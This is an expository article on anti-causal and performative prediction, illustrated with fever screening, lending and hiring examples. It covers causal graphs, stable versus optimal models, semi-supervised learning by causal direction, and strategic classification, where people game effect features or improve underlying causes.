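# Anti-causal prediction and causal cycles: predicting from effects of an outcome that the prediction changes

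## Background: causal graphs and predictions that change what they predict

Anti-causal prediction is the prediction of an outcome from its effects. For example, infection raises body temperature, so a nurse who finds a fever infers that an infection probably caused it. Much practical prediction works this way because effects are often easier to measure than causes. Any skill a fund manager has, for instance, can be observed only through the fund's returns.

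The method is sound as long as nobody acts on the reading. Once people do, it can fail in two ways. A traveller who expects a temperature check can take a fever-reducing drug, which lowers the reading without treating the infection. Or the reading can lead to treatment that cures the infection, so that the next reading depends on the earlier one as well as on the disease. When a model predicts an outcome from one of its effects and people act on the prediction, what goes wrong depends on which causal arrows connect the outcome, the measurement and the prediction.

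Airports have screened travellers for fever to catch infections, with modest results. Nishiura and Kamiya (2011), in *Fever screening during the influenza (H1N1-2009) pandemic at Narita International Airport, Japan*, studied nine travellers with confirmed H1N1 influenza who landed near Tokyo in 2009. Two of the nine had a temperature of 38.0°C or more on arrival, and five had taken cold medicine containing a fever-reducing drug. With so few people, the difference between medicated and unmedicated travellers was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the drugs hid the fevers. People often take such medicine simply to feel better, but some take it to evade screening. The South China Morning Post, in *Chinese told to comply with airport coronavirus checks after woman ‘evaded’ screening*, reported that a passenger from Wuhan who had travelled to France posted on social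 media that she had taken medicine to bring her temperature down. The effect on screening is the same whatever the motive. Wrotek, LeGrand and colleagues (2020), in *Let fever do its job*, point out that drugs that mask fever weaken the check, and that the person who took them may feel fine while still shedding virus.

### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations that generate the data, one for each variable. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine-learning textbook, give the equations the form

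Xᵢ := fᵢ(Pᵢ, Uᵢ)

where Pᵢ is a set of other variables in the model and Uᵢ is a noise variable that stands for every influence the model leaves out. The noise variables are independent of one another. The sign := has the same meaning as in a computer program: the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, never the reverse. The variables in Pᵢ are the parents, or direct causes, of Xᵢ, and Xᵢ is their child, or direct effect. An arrow from every parent to every child gives the causal graph.

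Such a model distinguishes observing a variable from setting it, which ordinary statistics does not do. Hardt and Recht illustrate the difference with an invented population in which half the people exercise. Those who exercise are never overweight and never develop heart disease. Those who do not exercise have a one-in-three chance of being overweight and, independently, a one-in-three chance of heart disease. The probability of heart disease is 1/6 in the whole population but 1/3 among overweight people, because none of them exercise. If the entire population is made overweight, by replacing the equation for weight with W := 1 and leaving the other equations alone, the probability of heart disease stays at 1/6, because nobody's exercise habits have changed.

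The replacement is an intervention, written do(W := 1). It deletes every arrow into W from the graph and keeps every arrow out of W. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves this correspondence between equations and arrows in general. In its example of a three-variable chain, intervening on the middle variable B leaves only the arrow B → C. Intervening on a variable can therefore change its effects but not its causes.

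Setting a variable and observing it sometimes give the same result. Hardt and Recht rearrange the population so that weight influences exercise and only overweight people ever exercise. In this version, do(W := 1) lowers the rate of heart disease from 5/18 to 1/6, which is also the rate among people observed to be overweight. The two populations have the same three variables but different causal arrows, and the arrows determine whether a correlation survives an intervention.

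Hardt and Recht confine themselves to acyclic models, in which no chain of arrows returns to its start. These models can usually still represent feedback if each variable is indexed by time. For example, investment at time 0 grows the economy at time 1, which raises investment at time 2. Fever may need a time index too. Wrotek and colleagues argue that fever is an evolved defence against infection. If so, today's fever affects tomorrow's illness as well as being a sign of today's. The evidence for that effect is mixed. Several observational studies that they review link fever to better survival, but a randomised trial in critically ill patients found neither a survival benefit nor clear harm from the fever-reducing drug acetaminophen.

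### A model with one cause and one effect

The smallest graph that contains both kinds of feature is the chain X → Y → Z, with the equations

X = U_X

Y = X + U_Y

Z = Y + U_Z

Y is the outcome. X is a cause feature, an input that causally influences the outcome, such as exposure to a virus. Z is an effect feature, an input that the outcome causally influences, such as temperature. The three noises are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the variances add along the chain, and X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and Z has variance 3.

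The usual measure of how well a model predicts Y is the mean squared error, the average of (Y − Ŷ)², where Ŷ is the prediction. With no features, the best prediction is the mean of Y, which is 0, and the error equals the variance of Y, which is 2.

The best prediction from X alone is Ŷ = X. X carries no information about U_Y, the rest of Y, so the error is 1.

Suppose we predict Y from Z alone, using Ŷ = bZ for some number b. The error is Y − bZ = (1 − b)Y − bU_Z, and its mean square is 2(1 − b)² + b², which is smallest at b = 2/3, where it equals 2/3. The best predictor shrinks Z towards 0 because part of any unusual value of Z comes from the noise U_Z.

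A linear predictor that uses both X and Z has the form Ŷ = aX + cZ. Its error, Y − Ŷ, is (1 − a − c)X + (1 − c)U_Y − cU_Z, with mean square (1 − a − c)² + (1 − c)² + c². Setting a = 1 − c removes the first term, and c = 1/2 minimizes the rest. The best predictor is therefore the average (X + Z)/2, with a mean squared error of 1/2.

| Features | Best predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
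| X (cause) | X | 1 |
| Z (effect) | (2/3)Z | 2/3 |
| X and Z | (X + Z)/2 | 1/2 |

With normally distributed noise, these are the best predictors of any form; with other noise, the two that use Z are the best linear ones. Adding Z to a model that already uses X halves the remaining error, and Z alone predicts better than X alone. More data on X would not close the gap, because U_Y represents the unrecorded influences on the outcome, and only Z, which is downstream of the outcome, reflects them. A model chosen only for accuracy would therefore include Z.

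But Z helps predict Y only when Z is observed rather than set. A person with an observed Z of 3 has an expected Y of 2. Under do(Z := 3), the arrow from Y to Z is removed, and the expected Y is 0, the population mean. The predictor (2/3)Z returns 2 in both cases. X has no parents in the chain, so setting it to 3 and observing it at 3 both give an expected Y of 3.

A modeller who wants accuracy would pick the features in the variable's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. Given their values, no further variable helps to predict it. In the chain, the blanket of Y is X and Z. The children's other parents are included because they help to interpret the children. For example, a normal temperature is weaker evidence of health in people recorded as having taken a fever-reducing drug than in others, even if taking the drug is itself unrelated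 to infection. Hardt and Recht call this "explaining away", in which holding a common effect fixed creates a correlation between its otherwise independent causes. The chain gives an extreme case, in which U_Z alone is useless for predicting Y, but a modeller who knew both Z and U_Z could recover Y exactly by subtracting U_Z from Z. The blanket includes both causes and effects because it is defined by which variables are informative when nobody intervenes in the system.

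### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is now called performative if its use changes the data or the outcome it is about. The idea is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins from his argument.

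The standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction is a loan. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that brought the idea into machine learning, opens with it. A bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The higher payments make default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) adds that under a model that predicted less risk, the bank would have offered cheaper loans, and some of the same applicants would have repaid them. None of this appears as an error in the bank's records, because the applicants with high predicted risk do default often.

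Traffic forecasts tend to change traffic in ways that make them wrong. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route, and it fills up. The forecast then looks wrong, although it may have been right about how much traffic there would have been without it.

Both patterns occur in hospitals. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of the field by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), contrasts a model that predicts death with one that predicts readmission. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. This makes the model look more accurate, even though it contributed to the harm. A high predicted risk of readmission can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which makes that model look less accurate. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether either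 model helps patients.

### Stability and optimality

Standard supervised learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when somebody deploys a model with parameters θ and people respond to it. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution after an intervention that sets the parameters to θ. The framework allows any kind of response, but it assumes that the same model produces the same distribution whenever somebody deploys it. The framework needs an extension to cover a population that learns slowly or remembers earlier models.

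Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from D. The risk that a deployed model actually incurs is Risk(θ, D(θ)), which Perdomo and colleagues call its performative risk. Since θ now appears in two places, there are two different ways to call a model the best one:

- A model θ* is performatively stable if Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ. It is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.
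- A model θ° is performatively optimal if Risk(θ°, D(θ°)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ. It has the lowest loss once each candidate faces the data that its own use would produce.

An analyst can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use, fitting a new model to those data and seeing whether the new model fits them better than the current one. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, and under suitable conditions repeated retraining converges to a stable model. Optimality is harder to verify, because data collected under one model do not in general show what another model would have caused.

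Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two notions come apart. A feature X takes the value +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the bias that exists anyway and ε is the strength with which the published score affects the coin. The model's predicted probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. With ε = 0 the best model is θ = μ. With ε above 0 the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Taking μ = ε = 0.2 gives these figures:

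| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads at X = +1 | Actual chance at X = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted as if ε were 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true, while the optimal model overstates the bias. The optimal model still has the lower loss because its exaggerated score makes the coin more biased, and a heavily biased coin is easier to predict than a nearly fair one.

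Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reach a low loss. Learning fits the current data better, while steering moves the data to where prediction is easier. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model has a loss of 0.194, against 0.188 for the stable model, so a firm that tested it offline would reject it. Its loss falls to 0.183 only after deployment, when the coin shifts. This is harmless with a coin, but with borrowers or voters, a rule that rewards low loss also rewards making people more predictable, and the definition of optimality doesn't take into account whether they are better off.

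### When the prediction itself is a cause of the outcome

The map D(θ) allows any response, so the theory is general but doesn't specify a mechanism. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study outcome performativity, a special case with a definite causal structure. A person's features x come from a fixed distribution, the model issues a prediction ŷ, and the outcome then occurs with probability p(x, ŷ). The outcome's dependence on the prediction adds an arrow Ŷ → Y to the graph.

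Their example is a school system that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate. The warning affects whether a pupil graduates, because the school then offers help, but it cannot change the pupil's earlier test scores. Accuracy and benefit can also be separate aims in this example. A school that minimises (ŷ − y)² is trying to forecast correctly. If it instead minimises 1 − y, where y = 1 means that the pupil graduates, it is trying to get pupils to graduate, whether or not the forecasts were right.

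Earlier, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the same graph and gave the arrow a strength, α. In their linear version, the outcome is a function of the features plus αŶ plus noise. Suppose an analyst learns to predict Y from data gathered under one deployed model, and the institution then switches to another. The analyst's squared-error loss rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If α is 0.5 and the predictions differ by 1 for everyone, the extra error is 0.25, however much data the analyst had. The lender has this problem whenever it updates the model that sets its interest rates.

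Outcome performativity leaves out gaming, in which people change their features to get a better prediction without changing the outcome. Kim and Perdomo say that their framework does not cover strategic classification, the branch of the theory that studies people who adapt their features to a classifier. Usually, strategic classification lets the features change and holds the relation between features and outcome fixed, while outcome performativity does the reverse.

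That division does not hold when a feature is an effect of the outcome. If we add an arrow Ŷ → Y to the chain X → Y → Z, the prediction changes Y and, through Y, also Z. A temperature taken before the prediction does not change, but the next reading reflects the treatment that the prediction led to, and a model that takes Z as input will use that reading. The features and the outcome then change together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues listed this problem, performativity in non-causal prediction, among those left for future work.

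## Causal and anti-causal prediction tasks

In the chain X → Y → Z, predicting Y from its cause X is a causal task, and predicting Y from its effect Z is an anti-causal one. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) draws this distinction and gives handwritten digit recognition as an example of an anti-causal task. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image, and a classifier has to infer the intended digit from that image. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) argues that most machine-learning tasks are anti-causal, because the labels usually represent the causes of the observations.

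### Independence of cause and mechanism

The joint distribution of a cause C and its effect E factors into P(C), which describes how common each value of the cause is, and P(E|C), the mechanism that turns a given cause into an effect. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that neither part contains information about the other, and that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. C and E can still be strongly correlated, because the assumption is about the two distributions, not the two variables. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) state the assumption formally in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*. Up to a constant, the shortest description of the joint distribution is as long as the shortest descriptions of P(C) and P(E|C) combined, so knowing one part does not help shorten the description of the other.

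The same joint distribution also splits the other way, into P(E) and P(C|E), but these two parts generally do share information, because both depend on P(C) and P(E|C):

P(E) = Σ P(E|C) P(C), summed over the values of C

P(C|E) = P(E|C) P(C) / P(E)

The assumption is plausible for a law of nature that works the same way on any input, but it can fail. Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, gives the price of precious stones as a counterexample. The price depends on how the stones are distributed, so a change in the distribution of the cause also changes the relation between a stone and its price. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that some mechanisms may have evolved together, and that a hidden common cause can link P(C) to P(E|C).

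### What unlabelled inputs can add

A hospital may have thousands of temperature readings but only a few confirmed diagnoses. Semi-supervised learning uses such unlabelled inputs (feature values without matching outcomes) to try to improve a predictor. Whether they can help depends on the causal direction between the features and the outcome.

In the causal task, unlabelled values of X improve the estimate of P(X), which by assumption contains no information about P(Y|X). A million extra values of X would show that X has variance 1, but the best predictor, Ŷ = X, has slope 1 whatever that variance is.

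In the anti-causal task, the slope of the best predictor is Var(Y)/Var(Z), which equals 1 − Var(U_Z)/Var(Z). Suppose a modeller knows how the thermometer works, including that its noise has variance 1. The modeller can then learn from unlabelled readings that Z has variance 3, and work out that the slope must be 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 without using any diagnoses. This would be impossible without knowing something about the mechanism, so semi-supervised methods always need some assumption that links P(Z) to P(Y|Z). A common choice is the cluster assumption, that points in the same cluster have the same label. For example, if temperatures fall into two groups, the boundary between the sick and the well probably lies in the gap.

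Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled inputs can still lower the average error in a causal task. A modeller who fits a straight line to a curved relation can use them to find out which inputs are common and make the line fit best for those inputs. But unlabelled inputs do not improve knowledge of Y at any given X.

To test the prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from earlier studies by causal direction and compared the published results. In 26 classification datasets, they looked at self-training, in which a model labels the unlabelled data and then learns from its own labels. Self-training did not significantly reduce the error in the three causal datasets, but it helped in several of the others. In 31 regression datasets, a semi-supervised method reduced the error in all seven they judged anti-causal (p = 0.0156) and made little difference in the nine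 they judged causal (p = 0.6523).

This evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. With seven datasets, the smallest p-value that a two-sided test of this type can produce is 0.0156, and a null result from nine datasets is weak evidence that the true effect is zero. The authors also describe their sorting of the classification datasets as subjective. They counted a dataset as anti-causal if even one feature was an effect of the outcome, was in a cycle with it or shared a hidden cause with it.

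*On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) later proved this claim for parametric models, which are described by a fixed set of parameters, showing that unlabelled data contribute nothing in the causal direction and are always useful in the anti-causal one. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) simulated data so that they knew the causal direction. They gave each method 40 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples and repeated the test on 100 datasets per causal graph. When all features were causes of the label, a classifier trained on the labelled examples alone was right 62.7% of the time, and seven standard semi-supervised methods changed this by between −0.8 and +0.2 percentage points. There was little to gain, however, since even the true labels of all 10,000 unlabelled examples would have added only 4.8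 points.

When all features were effects, the true labels would have added 9.0 points of accuracy. The best standard method gained 3.3 points, and the others gained less than 1 or lost accuracy. The anti-causal direction makes an improvement possible, but a method must make the right assumption about the mechanism to achieve it.

### Which relation survives a shift

The same assumption determines what a modeller can carry over to a new population. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes. In a causal task the inputs are causes, so there is no reason for the mechanism P(Y|X) to change with them. Suppose the variance of X in the chain rises from 1 to 4 because exposure to a virus varies more in the new population. The best predictor from X is still Ŷ = X, and its mean squared error is still 1.

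Under label shift, the distribution of the outcome changes, but P(Z|Y), the mechanism that produces the effect, stays the same. P(Y|Z), which the predictor uses, also changes. The wider spread of X raises the variance of Y from 2 to 5. The thermometer works as before, but the best slope for predicting Y from Z rises from 2/3 to 5/6. The old predictor now has an error of 1, compared with 5/6 for the new one.

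The remedy is to keep P(Z|Y) and recompute the prediction by Bayes' rule with the new distribution of the outcome, P′(Y):

P′(Y|Z) = P(Z|Y) P′(Y) / P′(Z)

For example, suppose 80% of infected travellers and 10% of uninfected ones have a fever. If 10% of travellers are infected, a traveller with a fever has a 47% chance of being infected. If half are infected, the chance is 89%.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) applies this to medicine, where diagnosis is usually anti-causal and prognosis causal. When the mix of patients changes, a diagnostic model still distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones as well as before (discrimination), but its predicted risks no longer match the actual frequencies (calibration). A prognostic model stays calibrated, but its discrimination changes.

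Either relation may fail in practice. Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, consider medical images that depend on both the disease and the hospital's protocols, so P(Z|Y) differs between hospitals. They report that their method for separating the two influences reached 84.4% accuracy on Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, against 65.5% for the best method they compared it with. The gap suggests that differences between hospitals matter, although the method's developers ran the comparison themselves.

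### What a response to the prediction breaks

Gaming changes P(Z|Y). Suppose half of the infected travellers take a drug that removes their fever, so the share of infected travellers with a fever falls from 80% to 40%. If 10% of travellers are infected, the chance that a traveller without a fever is infected rises from 2.4% to 6.9%. A modeller who still uses 80% in Bayes' rule will get the wrong answer, even if they know exactly how many travellers are infected. But the drug does not change how exposure leads to infection, so P(Y|X) stays the same.

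Outcome performativity, in which the prediction itself influences the outcome, changes P(Y|X). Suppose treatment lowers the severity of an illness by half the predicted value, so that Y = X − ½Ŷ + U_Y. If doctors use the predictor Ŷ = X, the outcome becomes ½X + U_Y, and the predictor's error rises from 1 to 1.25. The thermometer still measures whatever illness remains, so P(Z|Y) does not change. A model that uses only causes therefore has no special protection against outcome performativity. The mechanism P(Y|X, Ŷ), which includes the prediction as a cause of Y, stays fixed.

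Deploying a model also undermines the assumption that the parts of the system change separately. People may respond to one published model by gaming a symptom, avoiding exposure and seeking treatment, which changes P(Z|Y), P(X) and P(Y|X) at once.

### Hard cases

Intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes, so an intervention can in principle determine the direction of a causal arrow. Many real features are still harder to classify as causes or effects than X and Z.

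Doctors predict disease from both its causes (risk factors) and its effects (symptoms). Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that in such mixed tasks, the useful information in unlabelled data is in P(effects|causes). In the chain, for example, Z is a noisy copy of Y, so regressing Z on X gives the same slope, 1, as regressing Y on X. We can therefore estimate the causal relation between X and Y from unlabelled pairs of X and Z, but not from unlabelled values of X alone. The pairs also show that Z varies around X with variance 2. If the thermometer noise is known to have variance 1, the right weight on Z is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which gives the best predictor, (X + Z)/2.

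Moore and colleagues tested a graph with the same arrows as the chain. A classifier trained on 40 examples would have gained 22.2 points of accuracy from the true labels. Without those labels, a method that modelled both arrows jointly gained 16.2 points, and the best standard method gained 6.6. However, Moore and colleagues gave their method the correct graph, which a modeller with real data may not have. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tried a causal method on two medical datasets with 20 labelled patients each. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.9% for diabetes and from 52.6% to 71.9% for heart disease. But standard methods that ignored causal direction reached about 75% on heart disease.

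Adding the cause also restores some stability. The predictor (X + Z)/2 is still the best one when the variance of X rises to 4, because its weights depend only on the noises U_Y and U_Z. However, it can still be gamed through Z.

**A hidden common cause.** Suppose a lender predicts repayment from the phone an applicant uses, and income, which the lender does not observe, influences both. The phone is then neither a cause nor an effect of repayment. Suppose also that phone and repayment each equal income plus independent noise of variance 1. The best slope for predicting repayment from the phone is then 1/2 when income has variance 1 and 4/5 when it has variance 4. The slope for predicting the phone from repayment changes in the same way, so neither conditional distribution is stable when the variance of income changes.

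Schölkopf and colleagues group such features with effects because both can contain information about how to predict the outcome. That grouping suits the study of unlabelled data, but studying feedback requires separating the two. As with an effect, an applicant can change the prediction without changing repayment, in this case by borrowing a better phone. Unlike an effect, the phone stays the same if the loan's terms make repayment harder, so the lender can't detect that change from this feature.

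A credit history records past repayment and influences the terms of future loans, so it seems to be both an effect and a cause of repayment. Indexing the variables by time, as with investment and growth, removes the loop. Repayment of the first loan influences the history, which influences the interest rate on the second loan, which influences repayment of that loan. The borrower's underlying reliability influences both repayments.

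| Outcome to predict | Role of the credit history |
|---|---|
| Repayment of the first loan | Effect |
| Reliability when the first loan fell due | Effect |
| Repayment of the second loan | Cause, through the interest rate; also shares a hidden common cause, reliability |

Deleting a recorded default would not change whether the borrower repaid the first loan or how reliable they were in the past. It could still make the second loan easier to repay by lowering its interest rate.

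**Disputed direction.** The causal direction is open to dispute even for handwritten digits. The image is an effect of the label if the label records what the writer intended, but a cause of the label if it records what an annotator read in the image. Adding a stroke that makes a 1 look like a 7 would change the annotator's label but not the writer's intention. The two sets of labels may agree on nearly every image, so a modeller cannot tell the direction from the dataset alone and needs to know how people produced the labels. In other cases the direction depends on when the outcome is measured. For example, a programmer's open-source contributions are an effect of the skill they already had and a cause of the skill they have a year later.

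## Gaming: changing the sign of an outcome without changing the outcome

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to show what happens once applicants learn of the rule. Parents could game it by filling an attic with cheap books that nobody reads, which would raise the prediction for their child without changing the child's prospects. If they read the books to the child instead, the child might do better at school, which would make the response an improvement rather than gaming.

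### A published rule and a cost of changing features

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person on the basis of features x. Each person then picks new features x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′. The choice that achieves the maximum is the person's best response. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person makes the cheapest move that secures acceptance if it costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing. The institution wants its decision to match the person's true class at the original features. That class never changes in the model, so every response counts as gaming by assumption.

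An institution that can foresee the response can allow for it. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs the parents 0.02 in the units of the game. Parents will then buy books to get their child in only if they need fewer than 100. If the school sets the bar at 150, families who started with more than 50 books reach it and the rest don't try, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. But every family that started with between 50 and 150 books has to buy more for no educational purpose.

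The cost of books depends only on a price for the state a family starts in and a price for the state it reaches. For such "separable" costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can get as close as we like to the best achievable accuracy. For general costs, even getting near the best is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly on large problems. They also tried the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that roughly reflected what a spammer loses by changing a message. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

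These results assume that people know the rule and respond to it optimally. Podimata (2025) surveys the field in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* and finds that most later work keeps both assumptions, although people seldom know the whole rule in practice. There are several models of partial knowledge, but none has become standard.

### When a response counts as improvement

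Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, drop the assumption that the outcome stays fixed. They treat a person's response as an intervention on the features in a structural causal model. If Δ(x, f) stands for the features that a person with features x chooses in response to f, the improvement due to f is

I(f) = E[Y_{X := Δ(X, f)}] − E[Y]

The first term is the average outcome after everyone has responded, with each person's noise terms held at their earlier values. The second is the average outcome before anyone responds. I(f) is therefore the average causal effect on Y of exposing the population to the rule. Miller and colleagues say that f incentivizes improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. They also define the same quantity for people with given features, because a rule that leads some people to study and others to cheat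 may still have a positive I(f).

The running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions. Applicants who learn of this contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the rule produces better engineers, but if skill leads people to contribute and contributing teaches them nothing, the rule produces only more contributions. The company sees the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

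Even with unlimited data, it may be impossible to tell which case holds. With normally distributed noise, the chain X → Y → Z has the same joint distribution as a reversed chain with Y = (2/3)Z + noise and X = (1/2)Y + noise. But raising Z by 1 raises Y by 2/3 in the reversed chain and has no effect on Y in the original.

Miller and colleagues formalize this by proving that designing for improvement is at least as hard as a kind of causal discovery: finding the direction of each causal link when we know only which variables are directly linked. Suppose a solver takes any joint distribution and any cost function, and either returns a rule with I(f) > 0 or correctly reports that none exists. To orient the link between A and B, we make B the outcome and choose a cost function that is zero for changes to A and greater than the benefit of a good score for any other change. If A causes B, some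 change to A raises B, so the solver must return a rule that induces it. If B causes A, no change to A can affect B, so the solver must report that no such rule exists. Calling the solver once per link orients the whole graph.

The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This is true of a broad class of models with additive noise, but it fails if, for example, Y is X multiplied by independent noise with mean 0. X then influences Y, but no setting of X changes Y's average.

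A designer also cannot avoid this problem by assuming, as some earlier work did, that an action's cost increases with how much it raises the outcome and is zero if it does not raise it. Miller and colleagues show that anyone who could construct such a cost function from data could also use it to determine the directions of the edges in the causal graph.

Miller and colleagues say that the theorem is not a hardness result, because experiments or knowledge of the subject can supply the arrows in the causal graph. The theorem also concerns only a solver that works for every outcome and every cost function. A school that already knows that practice makes pupils better at mathematics can reward practice without working out the rest of the graph. But the school can't learn from correlations alone that it should reward practice.

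### Do effect features invite gaming?

If only changes to causes can improve an outcome, it seems to follow that a model which uses effects will be gamed. Spelled out for the chain X → Y → Z, the argument is this:

1. The prediction rises with Z, and people want a higher prediction.
2. Z is an effect of Y and not a cause of it.
3. An intervention on a variable changes only what lies downstream of that variable.
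4. People who want a higher prediction will change Z directly.
5. So the prediction will rise and Y will not.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and in the chain the claims about causal direction are true by construction. But the claim that people will change Z directly is doubtful, because they could instead raise X, which raises Y, which raises Z. Their choice depends on how difficult or expensive each route is, and the causal graph doesn't include that information.

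Example 3.1 of Miller and colleagues uses exactly this chain. The classifier uses only the effect feature, and we can take f(z) = z. A person changes the features by a = (a_x, a_z) at a cost of ½aᵀCa, where C is a symmetric matrix. The best response maximises a_z − ½aᵀCa, which gives Ca = (0, 1). When C has determinant 1, the solution is

a_x = −C₁₂ and a_z = C₁₁

Y moves one for one with X, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

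If C is the identity matrix, then a = (0, 1). Z rises by 1 and Y does not change, so the response is pure gaming. Now take

C = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]

which also has determinant 1. The best response is a = (1, 2). The person raises X by 1 and Z by 2, and Y rises by 1. The graph and the classifier are the same as before, and the classifier still ignores the only cause feature, yet I(f) has gone from 0 to 1.

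This matrix may look contrived, but it describes a natural situation. Let X be the time a programmer has spent studying, Y their skill and Z their open-source record. The programmer can study, by an amount s, or pad the record with trivial contributions, by an amount p. Studying raises X by s, and through skill it raises Z by s as well. Padding raises only Z. So a_x = s and a_z = s + p. If the two activities are equally costly, at ½s² and ½p², the total is

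½a_x² + ½(a_z − a_x)² = ½(2a_x² − 2a_x a_z + a_z²)

which is ½aᵀCa with the second matrix. The programmer chooses s = p = 1. The identity matrix, by contrast, charges for every rise in Z, including the part that would have followed from studying anyway. In that sense the case of pure gaming is the more artificial of the two.

If studying costs k times as much as padding, at ½ks², the best choice is s = 1/k and p = 1.

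| Cost of studying relative to padding (k) | Rise in score, Z | Rise in skill, Y | Share of the rise in score that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 20% |

By Miller and colleagues' definition, the rule incentivizes improvement in all three rows. But the score rises by more than the skill in each, so the predicted improvement is larger than the real one. A positive I(f) therefore does not mean that the prediction remains accurate.

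The same thing happens outside the model with exams. A mark is an effect of what a student knows, yet exams lead students to study, because invigilators make cheating risky and students know the date months ahead. A traveller facing a temperature check, by contrast, can easily take a fever-reducing drug but has no time left to avoid infection. It is therefore reasonable to assume by default that people will game effect features when the effect is easy to fake or when they have no time to change its causes, but not otherwise. An institution can also reduce gaming by making faking harder or riskier, without changing its predictive model.

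Cause features also have weaknesses. A model uses a record of a traveller's exposure to a virus, such as a form, rather than the exposure itself. The record is an effect of the exposure and not a cause of illness, so a traveller can falsify it. Genuinely changing a cause may also do harm if people overdo it. For example, increasing training load builds fitness up to a point and then causes injury.

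### Which distributions change

An institution that only wants accurate predictions needs to know which relations in its data still hold after people respond, whether or not the response benefits them. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) divides features into causal ones, which influence the outcome, and "correlative" ones, which do not. The correlative features are informative because they are correlated with unrecorded causes of the outcome. Books in the home are better described as a correlative feature than as an effect. A child's success at school does not put books on the shelves, but the parents' education may influence both.

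If the classifier uses only correlative features, a response changes the distribution of the features, p(x), and the relation between features and outcome, p(y|x), but not the outcome itself. A home with 150 books after the rule takes effect may have had 60 before, and its child will do about as well as other children from homes with 60. If the classifier uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unrecorded causes, a response changes p(x) but not p(y|x). The outcomes also change, but in line with the old relation. This is covariate shift, which is much easier to handle.

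Without the independence condition, p(y|x) can change even when x is a cause of y and its effect stays the same. Suppose that motivated pupils take more extra classes and also read more on their own, which nobody records. If a university starts to reward extra classes, less motivated pupils will sign up too. The classes teach as much as before, but the average result among pupils who took many classes falls because fewer of them do the reading.

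Effect features behave differently from the correlative ones in this scheme, because an effect also moves when the outcome does. In the chain, the responses considered so far have these consequences:

| Response | P(Y given X) | P(Z given Y) | Best prediction of Y from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mean X | mean Y | (2/3)Z |
| Gaming: Z rises by 1 | unchanged | mean Y + 1 | (2/3)Z − 2/3 |
| Improvement: X, Y and Z rise by 1 | unchanged | unchanged | (2/3)Z + 1/3 |
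| Both: X and Y rise by 1, Z by 2 | unchanged | mean Y + 1 | (2/3)Z − 1/3 |

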